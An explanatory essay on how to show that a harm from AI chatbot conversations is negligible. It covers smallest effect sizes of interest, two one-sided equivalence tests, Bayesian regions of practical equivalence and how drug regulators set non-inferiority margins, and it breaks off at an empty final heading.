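# How small must a harm per interaction be to count as negligible? Setting a smallest effect size of interest for AI systems

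## What does a study show when it finds no effect?

A study that finds no clear difference between people who used an AI chatbot and people who did not, for instance in how distressed they are or whether they were misled about a medicine, does not prove that the chatbot is harmless. To show that a harm is negligible, researchers must first state how large it would have to be to matter, then check whether the data rule out a harm that large. Statisticians call this boundary the smallest effect size of interest. Drug testing has long used such boundaries, and psychology has adopted them more recently.

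### Measuring the effect of one conversation

An interaction here means one whole conversation between a person and an AI system. The per-interaction effect is the change that one conversation causes in a person's outcome, or in the chance of a harmful event, compared with a stated alternative, called the comparator. The choice of comparator can change both the size and the direction of the effect. Suppose worried people rate their distress from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. Their average is 42 after a conversation with a chatbot, 40 after a web search, 35 after a talk with a friend, and 45 after doing nothing. The chatbot adds 2 points of distress compared with the web search and 7 compared with the friend, but removes 3 compared with doing nothing.

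A difference in points means little to readers who do not know the scale, so researchers often divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. The result is the standardised mean difference, d. If distress scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a gap of 2 points is d = 0.1. In a more uniform group, with a standard deviation of 10, the same gap would be d = 0.2, so d depends partly on who took part.

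Other harms either happen or do not. Say that 30 of 10,000 chatbot conversations end with the user taking a wrong dose of a medicine, against 20 of 10,000 web searches. The risk difference is 0.3% minus 0.2%, or one extra wrong dose per 1,000 conversations. The risk ratio is 1.5. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2023), a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane's reviews of medical evidence, lists both measures. Adding up harm over many conversations requires the difference, because a ratio of 1.5 can mean few or many extra cases, depending on how common the event was to begin with.

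### Allowing for chance

Two groups can differ by chance alone. Suppose 100 people use the chatbot and 100 use the search engine, and their averages are 42 and 40. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the chatbot truly made no difference and every other assumption behind the calculation held. Here p = 0.48, so chance alone would produce a difference of at least 2 points between groups of this size about half the time. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or lower, so this one is non-significant. Because the calculation assumes there is no effect, it cannot also give the probability that there is no effect. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists reading the p-value as that probability first among 25 common misreadings.

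Researchers can test other sizes in the same way, asking whether the data would be surprising if the true effect were 1 point, 5 points or 10 points. The sizes that give a p-value above 0.05 make up the 95% confidence interval, which in this example runs from 3.5 points better to 7.5 points worse. Its top end is the upper confidence limit, the largest harm still compatible with the data at that level of confidence. Over many valid studies, 95% of the intervals built this way contain the true effect, but this does not mean that one particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. This distinction is hard to keep in mind. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, describe a survey of 562 Dutch students and researchers in which about 2% recognised that all six statements they were given about an interval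 were false.

Statistical power is the probability, worked out before a study starts, that the study will give a significant result if the true effect has some particular size. With 100 people per group, power is 81% if the chatbot really adds 8 points of distress, and 11% if it adds 2. So calling a study well powered makes no sense without naming the effect size.

### Two trials with the same p-value

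A non-significant result is just what one would expect if the true effect were close to zero. It is also what one would expect if the chatbot really added 2 points and the study had only 100 people per group, since 89 in 100 such studies would miss the effect. The p-value cannot separate these two readings. Take two invented trials of the same chatbot against the same search engine:

| | Small trial | Large trial |
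|---|---|---|
| People per group | 50 | 20,000 |
| Extra distress with the chatbot | 4 points | 0.2 points |
| p-value | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 95% confidence interval | −3.8 to 11.8 points | −0.2 to 0.6 points |

Both research teams could truthfully write "no significant effect (p = 0.32)". The small trial's data are consistent with a chatbot that calms people slightly and with one that adds almost 12 points of distress, more than half a standard deviation. The large trial's data rule out a harm much above half a point. Only the confidence interval shows this difference, and it accounts only for chance error. If distressed users had dropped out of the chatbot group before the final questionnaire, the large trial's interval would be narrow but too low.

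Researchers used to interpret null results using power, reasoning that if a study had a 90% chance of detecting an effect of some size and found no significant result, it had more or less ruled that size out. Greenland and colleagues explain why this fails. Suppose a study with 100 people per group has 90% power to detect a true effect of about 9.2 points, and the observed difference is 5.1 points. Testing that difference against zero gives p = 0.07, while testing it against 9.2 points gives p = 0.15, so the data fit the supposedly excluded harm better than they fit no harm. Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, no longer recommend using power to interpret results, though researchers still use it to choose a sample size.

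### The "negative" trials of medicine

Medical researchers used to call a trial "negative" when it showed no significant difference between treatments, and many then wrote that the treatment did not work. Freiman, Chalmers and colleagues (1978), in *The importance of beta, the type II error and sample size*, examined whether 71 such trials could have detected real improvements. Sixty-seven of the trials had more than a 10% chance of missing a true improvement of 25%, and 50 had more than a 10% chance of missing one of 50%. The 90% confidence intervals included a 25% improvement in 57 trials and a 50% improvement in 34. Freiman and colleagues concluded that many treatments labelled "no different from control" had not had a fair test.

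Sixteen years later, little had changed. Moher, Dulberg and Wells (1994), in *Statistical Power, Sample Size, and Their Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trials*, searched four years' issues of three leading journals and could calculate power for 70 negative trials. Only 16% had at least 80% power to detect a 25% difference, and 36% to detect a 50% difference, compared with 7% and 31% in the 1978 sample. Moher and colleagues added that differences of 25% and 50% may be very large, so even a trial with 80% power to detect them could have missed a smaller benefit that mattered.

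Altman and Bland (1995) make the same point in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, using a trial that compared the drug octreotide with injection treatment for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. If the difference they considered worthwhile was real, the trial had a 5% chance of a significant result, no better than if the treatments had been identical. The confidence interval allowed for differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points, but the investigators still concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

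Their other example cost more. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, only five had shown a significant effect. Pooled together, the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%, but the run of non-significant results had long delayed recognition of the treatment's value. (The note also cites the 1978 review, with a slip: it places the 71 trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of 1978–9, whereas Moher and colleagues describe them as coming from 20 journals between 1960 and 1977.)

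In *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023) took the main result of 23,551 trials in Cochrane's database, subtracted the scatter that chance alone would add, and estimated how large the true effects were relative to the noise. The estimated median power was 13%, and only 12% of trials reached 80%. This is power against the true effect, so any trial of a treatment that does almost nothing will have low power, even if nobody made a mistake. Still, the estimate rules out the assumption that a published trial would normally have detected a real effect.

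Perneger and Gayet-Ageron (2023), in *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results*, argue that the warning against reading a non-significant result as evidence of no effect can go too far. They compared 169 non-significant main results, published in six leading medical journals in 2021, with the effects the investigators had planned for. In 130 of the results (77%), the 95% confidence interval excluded the planned effect. About half of the results supported "no effect" over the planned effect by a factor of more than 100. Large, well-run trials therefore often show that a treatment falls short of what its investigators hoped for, but the interval can still include a smaller effect that is possibly worth having.

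In *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, Altman and Bland (2004) objected to a trial of adenoid removal whose investigators concluded that the operation was not effective. The investigators had been looking for a 25% reduction in further ear infections, and their confidence interval was still compatible with an absolute reduction of 18%.

Psychologists make the same mistake in print. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles and estimate that between 76% and 85% of articles that discuss a non-significant finding treat it as the absence of an effect. The coders counted mild phrases such as "the groups were similar", and where an article made several statements, they picked the most revealing one. A softer standard would give a lower figure, but still a worrying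 one. More important for the question of negligible harm, none of the 599 articles had specified a smallest effect size of interest. Without one, readers can't tell how large a difference an author would still call "similar".

### Stating the limit in advance

The smallest effect size of interest is the smallest effect that would matter for the decision at hand. Whoever makes the decision treats anything smaller as negligible. The margin is the number used for this size as the limit in a test. Suppose a company would change its chatbot if one conversation added 2 points of distress compared with a web search. The margin is then 2 points, or d = 0.1. The large trial above had an upper confidence limit of 0.6 points, so any harm is negligible by this standard. The small trial had an upper limit of 11.8 points, so the company has learned very little from it. An equivalence test makes this comparison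 formally, with a known error rate.

Once there is a margin, a significant result can be negligible too. With 200,000 people per group and the same difference of 0.2 points, the interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.3. The chatbot would almost certainly add some distress, but far too little to reach the company's margin. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) show the same pattern with heart rates in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, where they treat any difference of up to 3 beats per minute as irrelevant. They offer no general rule for choosing the margin, but they suggest questions to ask, such as what the smallest result is that would change clinical practice. They don't consider the subjectivity of the answer a flaw as long as researchers state and justify it.

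The choice of smallest effect size can change a study's conclusion. Harms and Lakens describe a fictional trial in which 664 people with back pain either take an eight-week meditation class or wait. Pain on a 100-millimetre scale falls by 2.30 mm in the class and by 0.39 mm among those who wait, with p = 0.10. Patients in earlier research began to feel "slightly better" at a difference of 9 mm. The confidence interval lies well inside that limit, so Harms and Lakens conclude that the class makes no meaningful difference. But they had based the size of the trial on a different smallest worthwhile effect, d = 0.30, which is about 4.5 mm on these data. Calculated from their averages, the 98% interval that goes with their strict 1% error rate runs from about 4.6 mm in favour of the class to 0.8 mm against it. The benefit is therefore negligible with a margin of 9 mm, but the trial is inconclusive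 with a margin of 4.5 mm, because the interval extends about 0.1 mm beyond it. This is one reason why Harms and Lakens want researchers to set the limit before they collect data.

The 9 mm limit is based on what one patient can feel. That is a sensible starting point for a treatment that a patient may or may not take, but it is not enough when a whole population is exposed. Altman and Bland ended their 1995 note with such exposures, including pesticide residues in drinking water. They warned that when risks are small, confidence intervals are likely to be wide, and that the importance of looking further depends on how serious the suspected harm is and how many people face it.

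If a chatbot caused one extra wrong dose of a medicine per million conversations, no user would notice, and a trial with 20,000 people per group would most likely contain no extra case. Over a billion conversations, there would be a thousand extra wrong doses. Distress is harder to add up, because a half-point increase after one conversation may be gone by the next morning, or it may build up in someone who comes back every day. A margin for a single conversation therefore depends on how many conversations there will be and what happens to the effect when the same person returns, neither of which a single conversation can show.

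## How does a test show that an effect is smaller than a set limit?

The company in the earlier example set its margin at 2 extra points of distress compared with a web search. Testing for equivalence against that margin limits how often people who use the test will wrongly call a harm negligible.

Unlike an ordinary significance test, which assumes the effect is zero, an equivalence test assumes the effect is big enough to matter. A trial with too few people can't rule this out, so failing to find an effect no longer counts as evidence that the chatbot's effect is negligible.

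### One test at each margin

The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure, often shortened to TOST. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains it for psychologists. The researcher picks a lower margin, −Δ, and an upper margin, +Δ, and then tries to reject two hypotheses: that the true effect is −Δ or lower, and that it is +Δ or higher. Each hypothesis has its own test statistic:

Lower test: t = (observed difference + Δ) ÷ standard error

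Upper test: t = (observed difference − Δ) ÷ standard error

The standard error is how much the observed difference would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with new people. If Δ were zero, both formulas would give the ordinary t-test.

Suppose 1,000 people each have one conversation with the chatbot and another 1,000 each do one web search. The chatbot group ends up 0.4 points more distressed on a scale with a standard deviation of 20, a difference of +0.02 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.045. A test of this difference against zero gives t = 0.44 and p = 0.66, which is far from statistically significant.

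With the company's margin of 2 points, or 0.10 standard deviations, the lower test gives 0.12 ÷ 0.045 = 2.67 (p = 0.004) and the upper test gives −0.08 ÷ 0.045 = −1.78 (p = 0.04). Both p-values are below 0.05, so the company can reject both hypotheses and conclude that the effect lies between −0.10 and +0.10.

Both tests must succeed, because showing that the chatbot adds less than 2 points of distress does not show that it removes less than 2 points. Researchers who run two tests normally have to correct for the extra chance of a false positive, but here they do not. A false claim of equivalence is possible only if the true effect is at or beyond one of the margins and the test at that margin wrongly succeeds, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other test to succeed as well can only make this error rarer. Lakens therefore reports only the larger of the two p-values, here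 0.04. The error rate is highest when the true effect is exactly on a margin, and it falls as the effect moves further beyond it.

The procedure is also the same thing as checking a confidence interval. In a large sample, the upper test succeeds when t is −1.645 or lower. Multiply both sides by the standard error and move Δ across, and the condition becomes:

observed difference + 1.645 × standard error ≤ Δ

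The left-hand side is the top of the 90% confidence interval. The lower test likewise requires the bottom of the interval to be above the lower margin. So both tests succeed exactly when the whole interval lies within the margins. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error in its own tail. In the example, the interval runs from about −0.05 to +0.09, which is within ±0.10.

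Some researchers prefer a stricter rule. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, advises computer scientists to check the 95% interval, which amounts to running each test at 2.5%. For this trial the 95% interval runs from −0.07 to +0.11, so the chatbot fails under this rule even though it passed under the earlier one. Researchers therefore need to choose the error rate in advance, along with the margin.

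With a margin of 0.05, the trial fails under either convention, with p = 0.06 for the lower test and p = 0.25 for the upper test. This failure is not evidence that the chatbot adds 0.05 standard deviations of distress. The trial could not have passed with this margin, because its 90% interval extends 0.074 on each side of the observed difference. Even if that difference had been zero, the interval would have extended beyond the margin.

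The test is valid only if the standard error is correct. Krishnamachari warns against counting related observations as independent, for example treating a million data packets from one simulation run as a million experiments. Conversations with the same person are also related. If a trial had 1,000 people in each group and each person had 20 conversations, entering them as 20,000 independent results per group would shrink the standard error from 0.045 to 0.010. The chatbot would then appear to pass the 0.05 margin easily, even though the trial had no more people.

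### Why drug regulators needed a new test

Schuirmann (1987), *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, compares the procedure with its main alternative for testing whether two versions of a drug, such as a brand-name pill and its generic copy, put the same amount of the drug into the bloodstream on average.

Many analysts at the time used what Schuirmann called the power approach. They declared two products equivalent if the difference between them was not significant and the study had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference as large as the margin. Schuirmann showed that this approach can favor less precise studies. In his example, the margins are ±20 units and the observed difference is 10. With a standard error of 6, the products count as equivalent under the power approach. With a standard error of 2, they do not, because the difference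 is significant. The two one-sided tests lead to the opposite conclusions. A difference of 10 is far enough below 20 to establish equivalence when the standard error is 2, but not when it is 6.

Users of the power approach also misunderstood its error rate, which some believed was 5% and others 20%. Schuirmann calculated that its worst-case chance of wrongly declaring equivalence was about 6% in a small study of 12 people and 9.6% in a larger one, and that it would keep rising towards 20% as studies grew. For very precise studies the chance was close to zero, but in such studies even a trivial difference is significant, so the power approach would also reject products that differed by far less than the margin.

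Neither method can supply the margin. Schuirmann left it to experts in medicine and drug formulation, adding "(not by the statistician!)".

### Testing only for harm

For most harms, only one direction matters. Suppose the chatbot had reduced distress by 0.30 standard deviations, with the same standard error. The 90% interval would run from −0.37 to −0.23, entirely outside ±0.10, so the chatbot would fail the equivalence test because its benefit was larger than the limit.

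A non-inferiority test avoids this by dropping the lower hypothesis and keeping only the upper test. A significant result supports the conclusion that the chatbot is not worse than the comparator by more than the margin. Lakens describes this as an equivalence test with the lower bound set at infinity, and calls it a test for inferiority. By the calculation already shown, the upper confidence limit for the trial with a difference of +0.02 is 0.094. The chatbot is therefore non-inferior to a web search with a margin of 0.10 (p = 0.04), but the result is inconclusive with a margin of 0.05 (p = 0.25).

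The two-sided version is still useful when an effect in either direction could be harmful. For instance, a chatbot that shifts people's political opinions could be objectionable whether it moves them left or right, and a one-sided test would check the limit in only one direction.

### Four possible results

A difference test and an equivalence test answer separate questions, so researchers can run both on the same data. There are four combinations. The invented trials below all compare one chatbot conversation with one web search, with margins of ±0.10 standard deviations:

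| People per group | Difference | 90% interval | 95% interval | Different from zero? | Within the margins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.09 | −0.07 to 0.11 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.19 | 0.03 to 0.21 | Yes | Not shown |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.013 to 0.027 | 0.011 to 0.029 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | 0.10 | −0.13 to 0.33 | −0.18 to 0.38 | No | Not shown |

The first trial supports a claim that any harm is negligible. The last one supports no claim at all.

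The second trial found a harm, but the true effect could be 0.06, which is below the margin of 0.10, or 0.18, which is well above it. If the difference had been 0.30, the whole interval would have been above the margin and the harm would clearly have been too big. Both cases are classed as "significant and not equivalent", so anyone acting on the result needs the interval as well as the label.

The third trial found a harm that was statistically significant but negligible, at about a fifth of the margin. Such results are common with large datasets. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* (Lakens, Scheel and Isager, 2018) gives an example from a meta-analysis of the mathematics scores of about 7 million American schoolchildren. In third grade the gap between boys and girls was d = 0.04, with a standard error of 0.002. That is 20 standard errors above zero and 30 below the limit of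 0.1, a gap the original researchers considered trivial.

Some analysts run an equivalence test only after a difference test has come out non-significant. *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* objects that analysts who followed this rule exactly would never run an equivalence test on big datasets, because nearly every difference in them is statistically significant. This matters for AI companies, which can compare millions of users.

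### Points or standard deviations

A margin can be in raw units, such as 2 points of distress, or in standard deviations, such as d = 0.10. These two margins are equal only in a group with a standard deviation of 20.

A second trial might recruit a more uniform group of people, whose distress scores have a standard deviation of 10. With 250 people per group, it would have the same standard error in points as the first trial. If it also found a difference of 0.4 points, its 90% interval would again be −1.1 to 1.9 points. With a margin of 2 points, both trials would pass. With a margin of d = 0.10, the second trial would fail, because a tenth of its standard deviation is only 1 point. In a very mixed group with a standard deviation of 30, d = 0.10 would allow 3 points of extra distress.

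Lakens prefers standardised margins for much of psychology because they make it easier to plan and compare studies that use many different scales, but he recommends raw margins where standardising would cause problems. For a harm, raw units seem the better choice whenever people understand the scale, since the harm 2 extra points do to a user does not depend on how varied the other participants were. For events, the natural raw margin is a number of extra cases per 1,000 conversations.

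Converting between standardised and raw units is easy to get wrong, as one of Lakens's own examples shows. He re-analyses a failed attempt to replicate a finding that seeing organic food makes people judge others more harshly. He converts his margin of d = 0.48 to 0.384 points on a seven-point scale, using a standard deviation of 0.894. But 0.48 × 0.894 is 0.43. Multiplying by the variance, the square of the standard deviation, gives 0.384. The error makes his test slightly stricter than he intended, but the replication passes with either margin.

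### Choosing the margin before or after seeing the data

Suppose the company had not set a margin before the trial. It finds an upper confidence limit of 0.094, then declares any effect below 0.10 negligible. The calculation is the same as before, but the 5% error rate no longer applies, because the company would presumably have chosen 0.15 if the limit had been 0.14. Every chatbot would pass this way, including the harmful ones. Lakens therefore wants researchers to specify margins in advance, as clinical trials do, and to report them in the abstract next to any claim of equivalence.

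Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, think that testing against a chosen margin puts too much weight on a number few researchers can defend. The test's guarantee covers only that margin, so it means little if the margin is arbitrary. They propose reporting the smallest margin that the data support, which they call data-dependent. When only one direction matters, this margin is the upper confidence limit, which would be 0.094 in the example. Over many trials, the true effect would be below the reported limit at least 95% of the time.

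Koobs and Koning's main argument is about how a decision-maker can use the reported limit. They imagine a regulator who must recommend how much of a food people should eat when it contains a harmful substance at an unknown concentration. The higher the concentration, the worse the consequences of any given recommendation. The regulator can work out the consequences at the reported limit, and the true consequences will be worse than these at most 5% of the time, whatever the recommendation and even if the regulator chooses it after seeing the data. A pass or fail at a fixed margin is enough only if the consequences depend entirely on which side of the margin the true concentration lies. Koobs and Koning suspect that this is rare, since otherwise researchers would not find it so hard to choose a margin.

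Campbell and Gustafson had earlier objected to reporting margins this way because a test at a margin taken from the data succeeds by construction. Ng also objected, calculating that in an identical repeat of the study, a test at the same margin would succeed only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that these objections mistake the reported limit for a test result, and that the limit has its own guarantee, which is just as formal and more useful.

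They seem right about the guarantee. A regulator who wants to multiply a possible harm by a number of conversations needs the 0.094, and a bare "pass" would be of little use. But someone still has to decide whether 0.094 is negligible, and a company that decides after seeing the result is as free as before to choose the answer that suits it. A company can name the margin in advance and also report the tightest limit. According to Koobs and Koning, the European Medicines Agency's draft rules of 2025 still require a margin fixed in advance.

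A stated confidence level holds only if it was chosen before seeing the data. In the example, the upper limit is 0.094 at 95% confidence, 0.077 at 90% and 0.124 at 99%, and if readers can choose among these after seeing them, none of the stated levels holds any more. Koobs and Koning solve this with e-values, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true, and so reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. From these they build a curve of limits from which readers may choose afterwards, with a guarantee that holds on average over the levels people choose. This flexibility makes the limit higher. In the example, the version of their formula that works best when the true effect is zero gives about 0.13 at the 95% level instead of 0.094. E-values from independent studies can also be multiplied together, which makes it easy to combine several trials of the same chatbot.

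Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computations of eight language models and asked them whether anything had changed. He measured the answers by the probability that an altered run scores higher than an unaltered one, where 50% is pure guessing. Over 11,216 paired trials, the result was 50.07%. Instead of fixing a margin, Ferrara calculated the smallest one at which both one-sided tests would succeed, and reported that any advantage over guessing is below 0.15 percentage points. Few readers would dispute that this is tiny, so he didn't need to fix a margin. A harm of 0.094 standard deviations is harder to judge without one.

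### When the measurement is at fault

A poor experiment makes a difference harder to find, which makes it easier to conclude that there is none. Lakens calls this an inherent asymmetry between showing an effect and showing its absence. If people fill in the distress questionnaire carelessly, or if half of the chatbot group never open the chatbot, the two groups will look more alike than they should. A larger trial doesn't fix this, because it only narrows the interval around the wrong value. Lakens sees independent replication as the only real way to answer a sceptic.

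Ferrara guarded against this by training one model to report the alterations and putting it through the same procedure. It identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, so his measurements could detect the ability when it was there. A trial of distress could similarly include a group that reads upsetting material, to check that the questionnaire detects the increase in distress.

Even a good measurement applies only to the outcome measured. In one of Ferrara's models, the yes-or-no answers distinguished altered from unaltered runs no better than chance, but the confidence attached to those answers did so 64.7% of the time. Likewise, a chatbot could pass a strict margin for distress immediately after a conversation and still make people lonelier, or more distressed a week later. Each of these outcomes needs its own margin and test.

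### The Bayesian alternative

The 5% error rate limits how often, over many uses, the test will find a harm smaller than the margin when it isn't. It is not the probability that this chatbot's harm exceeds the margin. Bayesian methods do give that probability, but they need a prior, which is how likely each effect size was before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data gives the updated probabilities, called the posterior.

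In a Bayesian test, the counterpart of the two margins is the region of practical equivalence, the range of effects that the researcher treats as negligible. A common rule compares this region with the narrowest range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. If that range lies entirely inside the region, the researcher accepts that the effect is negligible. If it lies entirely outside, the researcher rejects this, and if it lies only partly inside, the researcher makes no decision.

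For the same trial of 1,000 people per group, a flat prior, which treats all effect sizes as equally likely, gives a 96% probability that the true effect is within ±0.10 and a 69% probability that it is within ±0.05. However, the 95% range runs from −0.07 to +0.11, so the rule gives no decision at ±0.10, where the two one-sided tests passed. The results differ only because the rule uses a 95% range and the tests use a 90% range.

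The prior can matter more. Suppose the company is already fairly confident that its chatbot has little effect, and its prior puts a 95% probability on effects within about ±0.10. The posterior range then runs from −0.05 to +0.08, and the same data now show a negligible effect. A critic would not accept that prior. Anyone using a Bayesian analysis to study a disputed harm therefore has to justify both the region and the prior in advance. A flat prior at least keeps the company's optimism out of the result.

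Another Bayesian method, the interval Bayes factor, measures how far the data shift the odds that the effect is inside the region. Suppose a wide prior puts half its probability on effects larger than about 0.7 standard deviations in either direction. The odds that the effect is within ±0.05 are then about 1 to 21 before the trial and a little better than 2 to 1 in favour after it. The Bayes factor is therefore nearly 50, which looks like strong evidence that the harm is negligible, even though there is still a 3 in 10 chance that the effect is outside the region.

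This fits what Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues found in 2021 when they compared the three approaches at their typical thresholds. *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests* reports that the interval Bayes factor was better at recognising true equivalence, but also declared equivalence more often when there was none. For a harm, falsely declaring equivalence leaves people exposed, so anyone using a Bayes factor for this purpose should check how often a chatbot whose true effect is exactly at the margin would pass the chosen threshold.

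## How do drug regulators choose a margin?

Drug regulators have worked on this problem for decades, because companies often can't test a new drug against a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient. If a drug that prevents strokes already exists, doctors can't ethically give half the patients a placebo. The company instead runs a non-inferiority trial against the existing drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to choose the margin in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016).

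The FDA mainly uses non-inferiority trials to find out whether a new drug works at all, meaning that it would have beaten a placebo if the trial had included one. Despite the name, a drug can pass and still be less effective than the older drug it was compared with.

### The whole effect and the acceptable loss

The FDA uses two margins. M1 is the whole effect of the established drug compared with a placebo, estimated from data. If the new drug is worse than the established one by less than M1, it is better than a placebo. M2 is the largest loss of that effect judged clinically acceptable, and it can never be larger than M1. If the established drug has only a small effect, a doctor might consider losing all of it unimportant, but a trial with a margin wider than M1 couldn't show that the new drug works.

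One of the FDA's examples is streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. In the pooled placebo-controlled trials, it cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval was 2.1 points, which the FDA used as M1. It then decided that any new clot-dissolving drug should keep at least half of this benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. In a trial called INJECT, the makers of reteplase ruled out an increase in deaths that large, and the FDA approved the drug.

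The FDA uses the low end of the interval for M1 because a useless drug can pass if M1 is larger than the old drug's true effect. Regulators also usually apply the stricter of the two rules described earlier, so the whole 95% interval has to clear the margin.

### The warfarin calculation

Warfarin prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. Researchers published six placebo-controlled trials of it between 1989 and 1993. A later trial, SPORTIF V, compared it with a new drug, ximelagatran. The FDA works out the margin for SPORTIF V with the fixed-margin method:

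1. Pool the six old trials. Patients on warfarin had 0.361 times as many strokes and other clots as patients on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.248 to 0.527.
2. Take the end of the interval where warfarin works least well, 0.527.
3. Turn the ratio round. Going without warfarin multiplies the risk by 1 ÷ 0.527 = 1.898, which is M1.
4. Keep half of the effect. Statisticians halve a ratio on the logarithmic scale, which is the same as taking the square root, and this gives an M2 of 1.378.

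Patients on ximelagatran had 1.39 times the risk of patients on warfarin, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.12. An ordinary significance test would have shown no significant difference between the drugs, because the interval includes 1. But the upper limit of 2.12 is above M2 and even M1, so the data were compatible with ximelagatran being no better than a placebo.

The synthesis method uses the same data without fixing a margin as a number. The analyst decides only what share of the old drug's effect the new drug must keep, then combines the old and new trials in one calculation. On the logarithmic scale, ximelagatran's disadvantage was 0.329 and half of warfarin's benefit was 0.51, which leaves 0.181 in ximelagatran's favour. Dividing by the combined standard error gives a test statistic of −0.79, and ximelagatran would have needed −1.96 or lower. (The FDA's calculation uses a standard error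 of 0.154 for warfarin's effect, although the interval above implies about 0.19. With 0.19 the result is −0.77, so the conclusion stands.)

Ximelagatran fails under both methods, but the methods can disagree. The synthesis method takes the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, while the fixed-margin method in effect adds the standard errors, which always gives a larger number. If the observed risk in SPORTIF V had been the same for both drugs, with the standard error unchanged, the upper limit would have been about 1.53, and ximelagatran would still have failed against the fixed margin of 1.378. It would have passed under the synthesis method, with a statistic of about −2.2.

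The FDA recommends the fixed-margin method for M1, because its extra caution leaves some room for error in the historical evidence, but accepts the synthesis method for M2. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) notes in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) that the synthesis method sets no margin on the scale of the outcome, so nobody can judge beforehand whether the loss it allows would matter to patients. In its *Comments on Draft FDA "Guidance for Industry"*, the European Federation of Statisticians in the Pharmaceutical Industry objected that the FDA's 2010 draft set a different standard of proof for drugs tested against another drug than for drugs tested against a placebo.

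### Does the old drug still work as well?

These calculations all assume that the old drug has the same effect in the new trial as it had in the old ones. This is called the constancy assumption, and the new trial's investigators can't check it directly because the trial has no placebo group. The effect may differ if doctors now give patients other medicines as well, or treat milder cases. The FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors for heart failure, which reduced deaths in trials where patients also took diuretics and often digoxin. Patients now commonly take beta blockers and spironolactone too, and no one knows whether ACE inhibitors reduce deaths as much when added to those.

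The choice of effect measure can make the assumption more or less plausible. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a drug always cuts the failure rate by a quarter. If 80% of untreated patients would fail, the drug prevents 20 failures per 100 patients, but if only 20% would fail, it prevents 5. A margin of 20 percentage points based on the first population would be four times the drug's whole effect in the second. Something similar happened with streptokinase as the death rate among placebo patients fell over the years, so the FDA switched to ratios for later clot-dissolving drugs.

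Sometimes the historical record does not support any margin. Between 1974 and 1980, researchers published six large trials of aspirin after a heart attack. In the first five, fewer patients died on aspirin, but in the sixth and largest, slightly more did. The pooled risk ratio was 0.86, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.08. The interval includes 1, which would mean aspirin has no effect, so there is no M1, and the FDA concludes that companies cannot use aspirin as the comparator when the outcome is death.

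If a drug's effect is very large, much cruder evidence can be enough. No one has run placebo-controlled trials of antibiotics for bacterial pneumonia, but in studies from the 1920s to the 1960s, between 31% and 82% of untreated patients died, compared with 5% to 17% of treated patients. The FDA accepts a margin of about 10 percentage points on this basis.

### Why a careless trial passes more easily

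Investigators also have to show that their trial could have detected a difference if there was one. Regulators call this ability assay sensitivity. Missed doses and vague measurements hide differences between drugs, just as carelessly written questionnaires would in a trial that measures distress. These problems usually make it harder to show that a drug beats a placebo, but easier to show that it is not much worse than another drug.

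Suppose 50% of patients with some infection recover untreated, 70% recover on the old drug and 58% on the new one. The margin is 10 percentage points, half of the old drug's effect. In a well-run trial with 1,500 patients per group, the difference would be about 12 points, with an upper limit of 15.4, so the new drug would fail. Now suppose half of each group takes none of the tablets. The recovery rates become 60% and 54%, so the difference shrinks to 6 points, with an upper limit of 9.5. The new drug passes, although its benefit is 60% smaller than the old drug's.

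Statisticians usually protect a trial from bias by analysing patients in the group to which they were assigned, whether or not they took the treatment. The FDA warns that this is not necessarily cautious in a non-inferiority trial, because it includes people who did not take their treatment. Leaving these people out can also introduce bias, and the EMA tells companies generally to avoid it. The EMA wants companies to say in advance how they will treat events such as stopping or switching treatment. If patients switch to the other group's drug, the analysis should not ignore the switch. This approach follows an addendum to guideline E9 of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards.

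The FDA lists depression, anxiety, insomnia and pain among the conditions for which well-designed trials often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo. If two anxiety drugs look equally good in a trial, both may work, or the trial may have been unable to distinguish either from a placebo. The best solution is to add a third group that receives a placebo, if this is ethical. ICH's E10 guideline generally rules out a placebo group when an available treatment prevents death or irreversible injury, but allows one when patients risk only discomfort and know about the alternatives.

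### How standards can drift downwards

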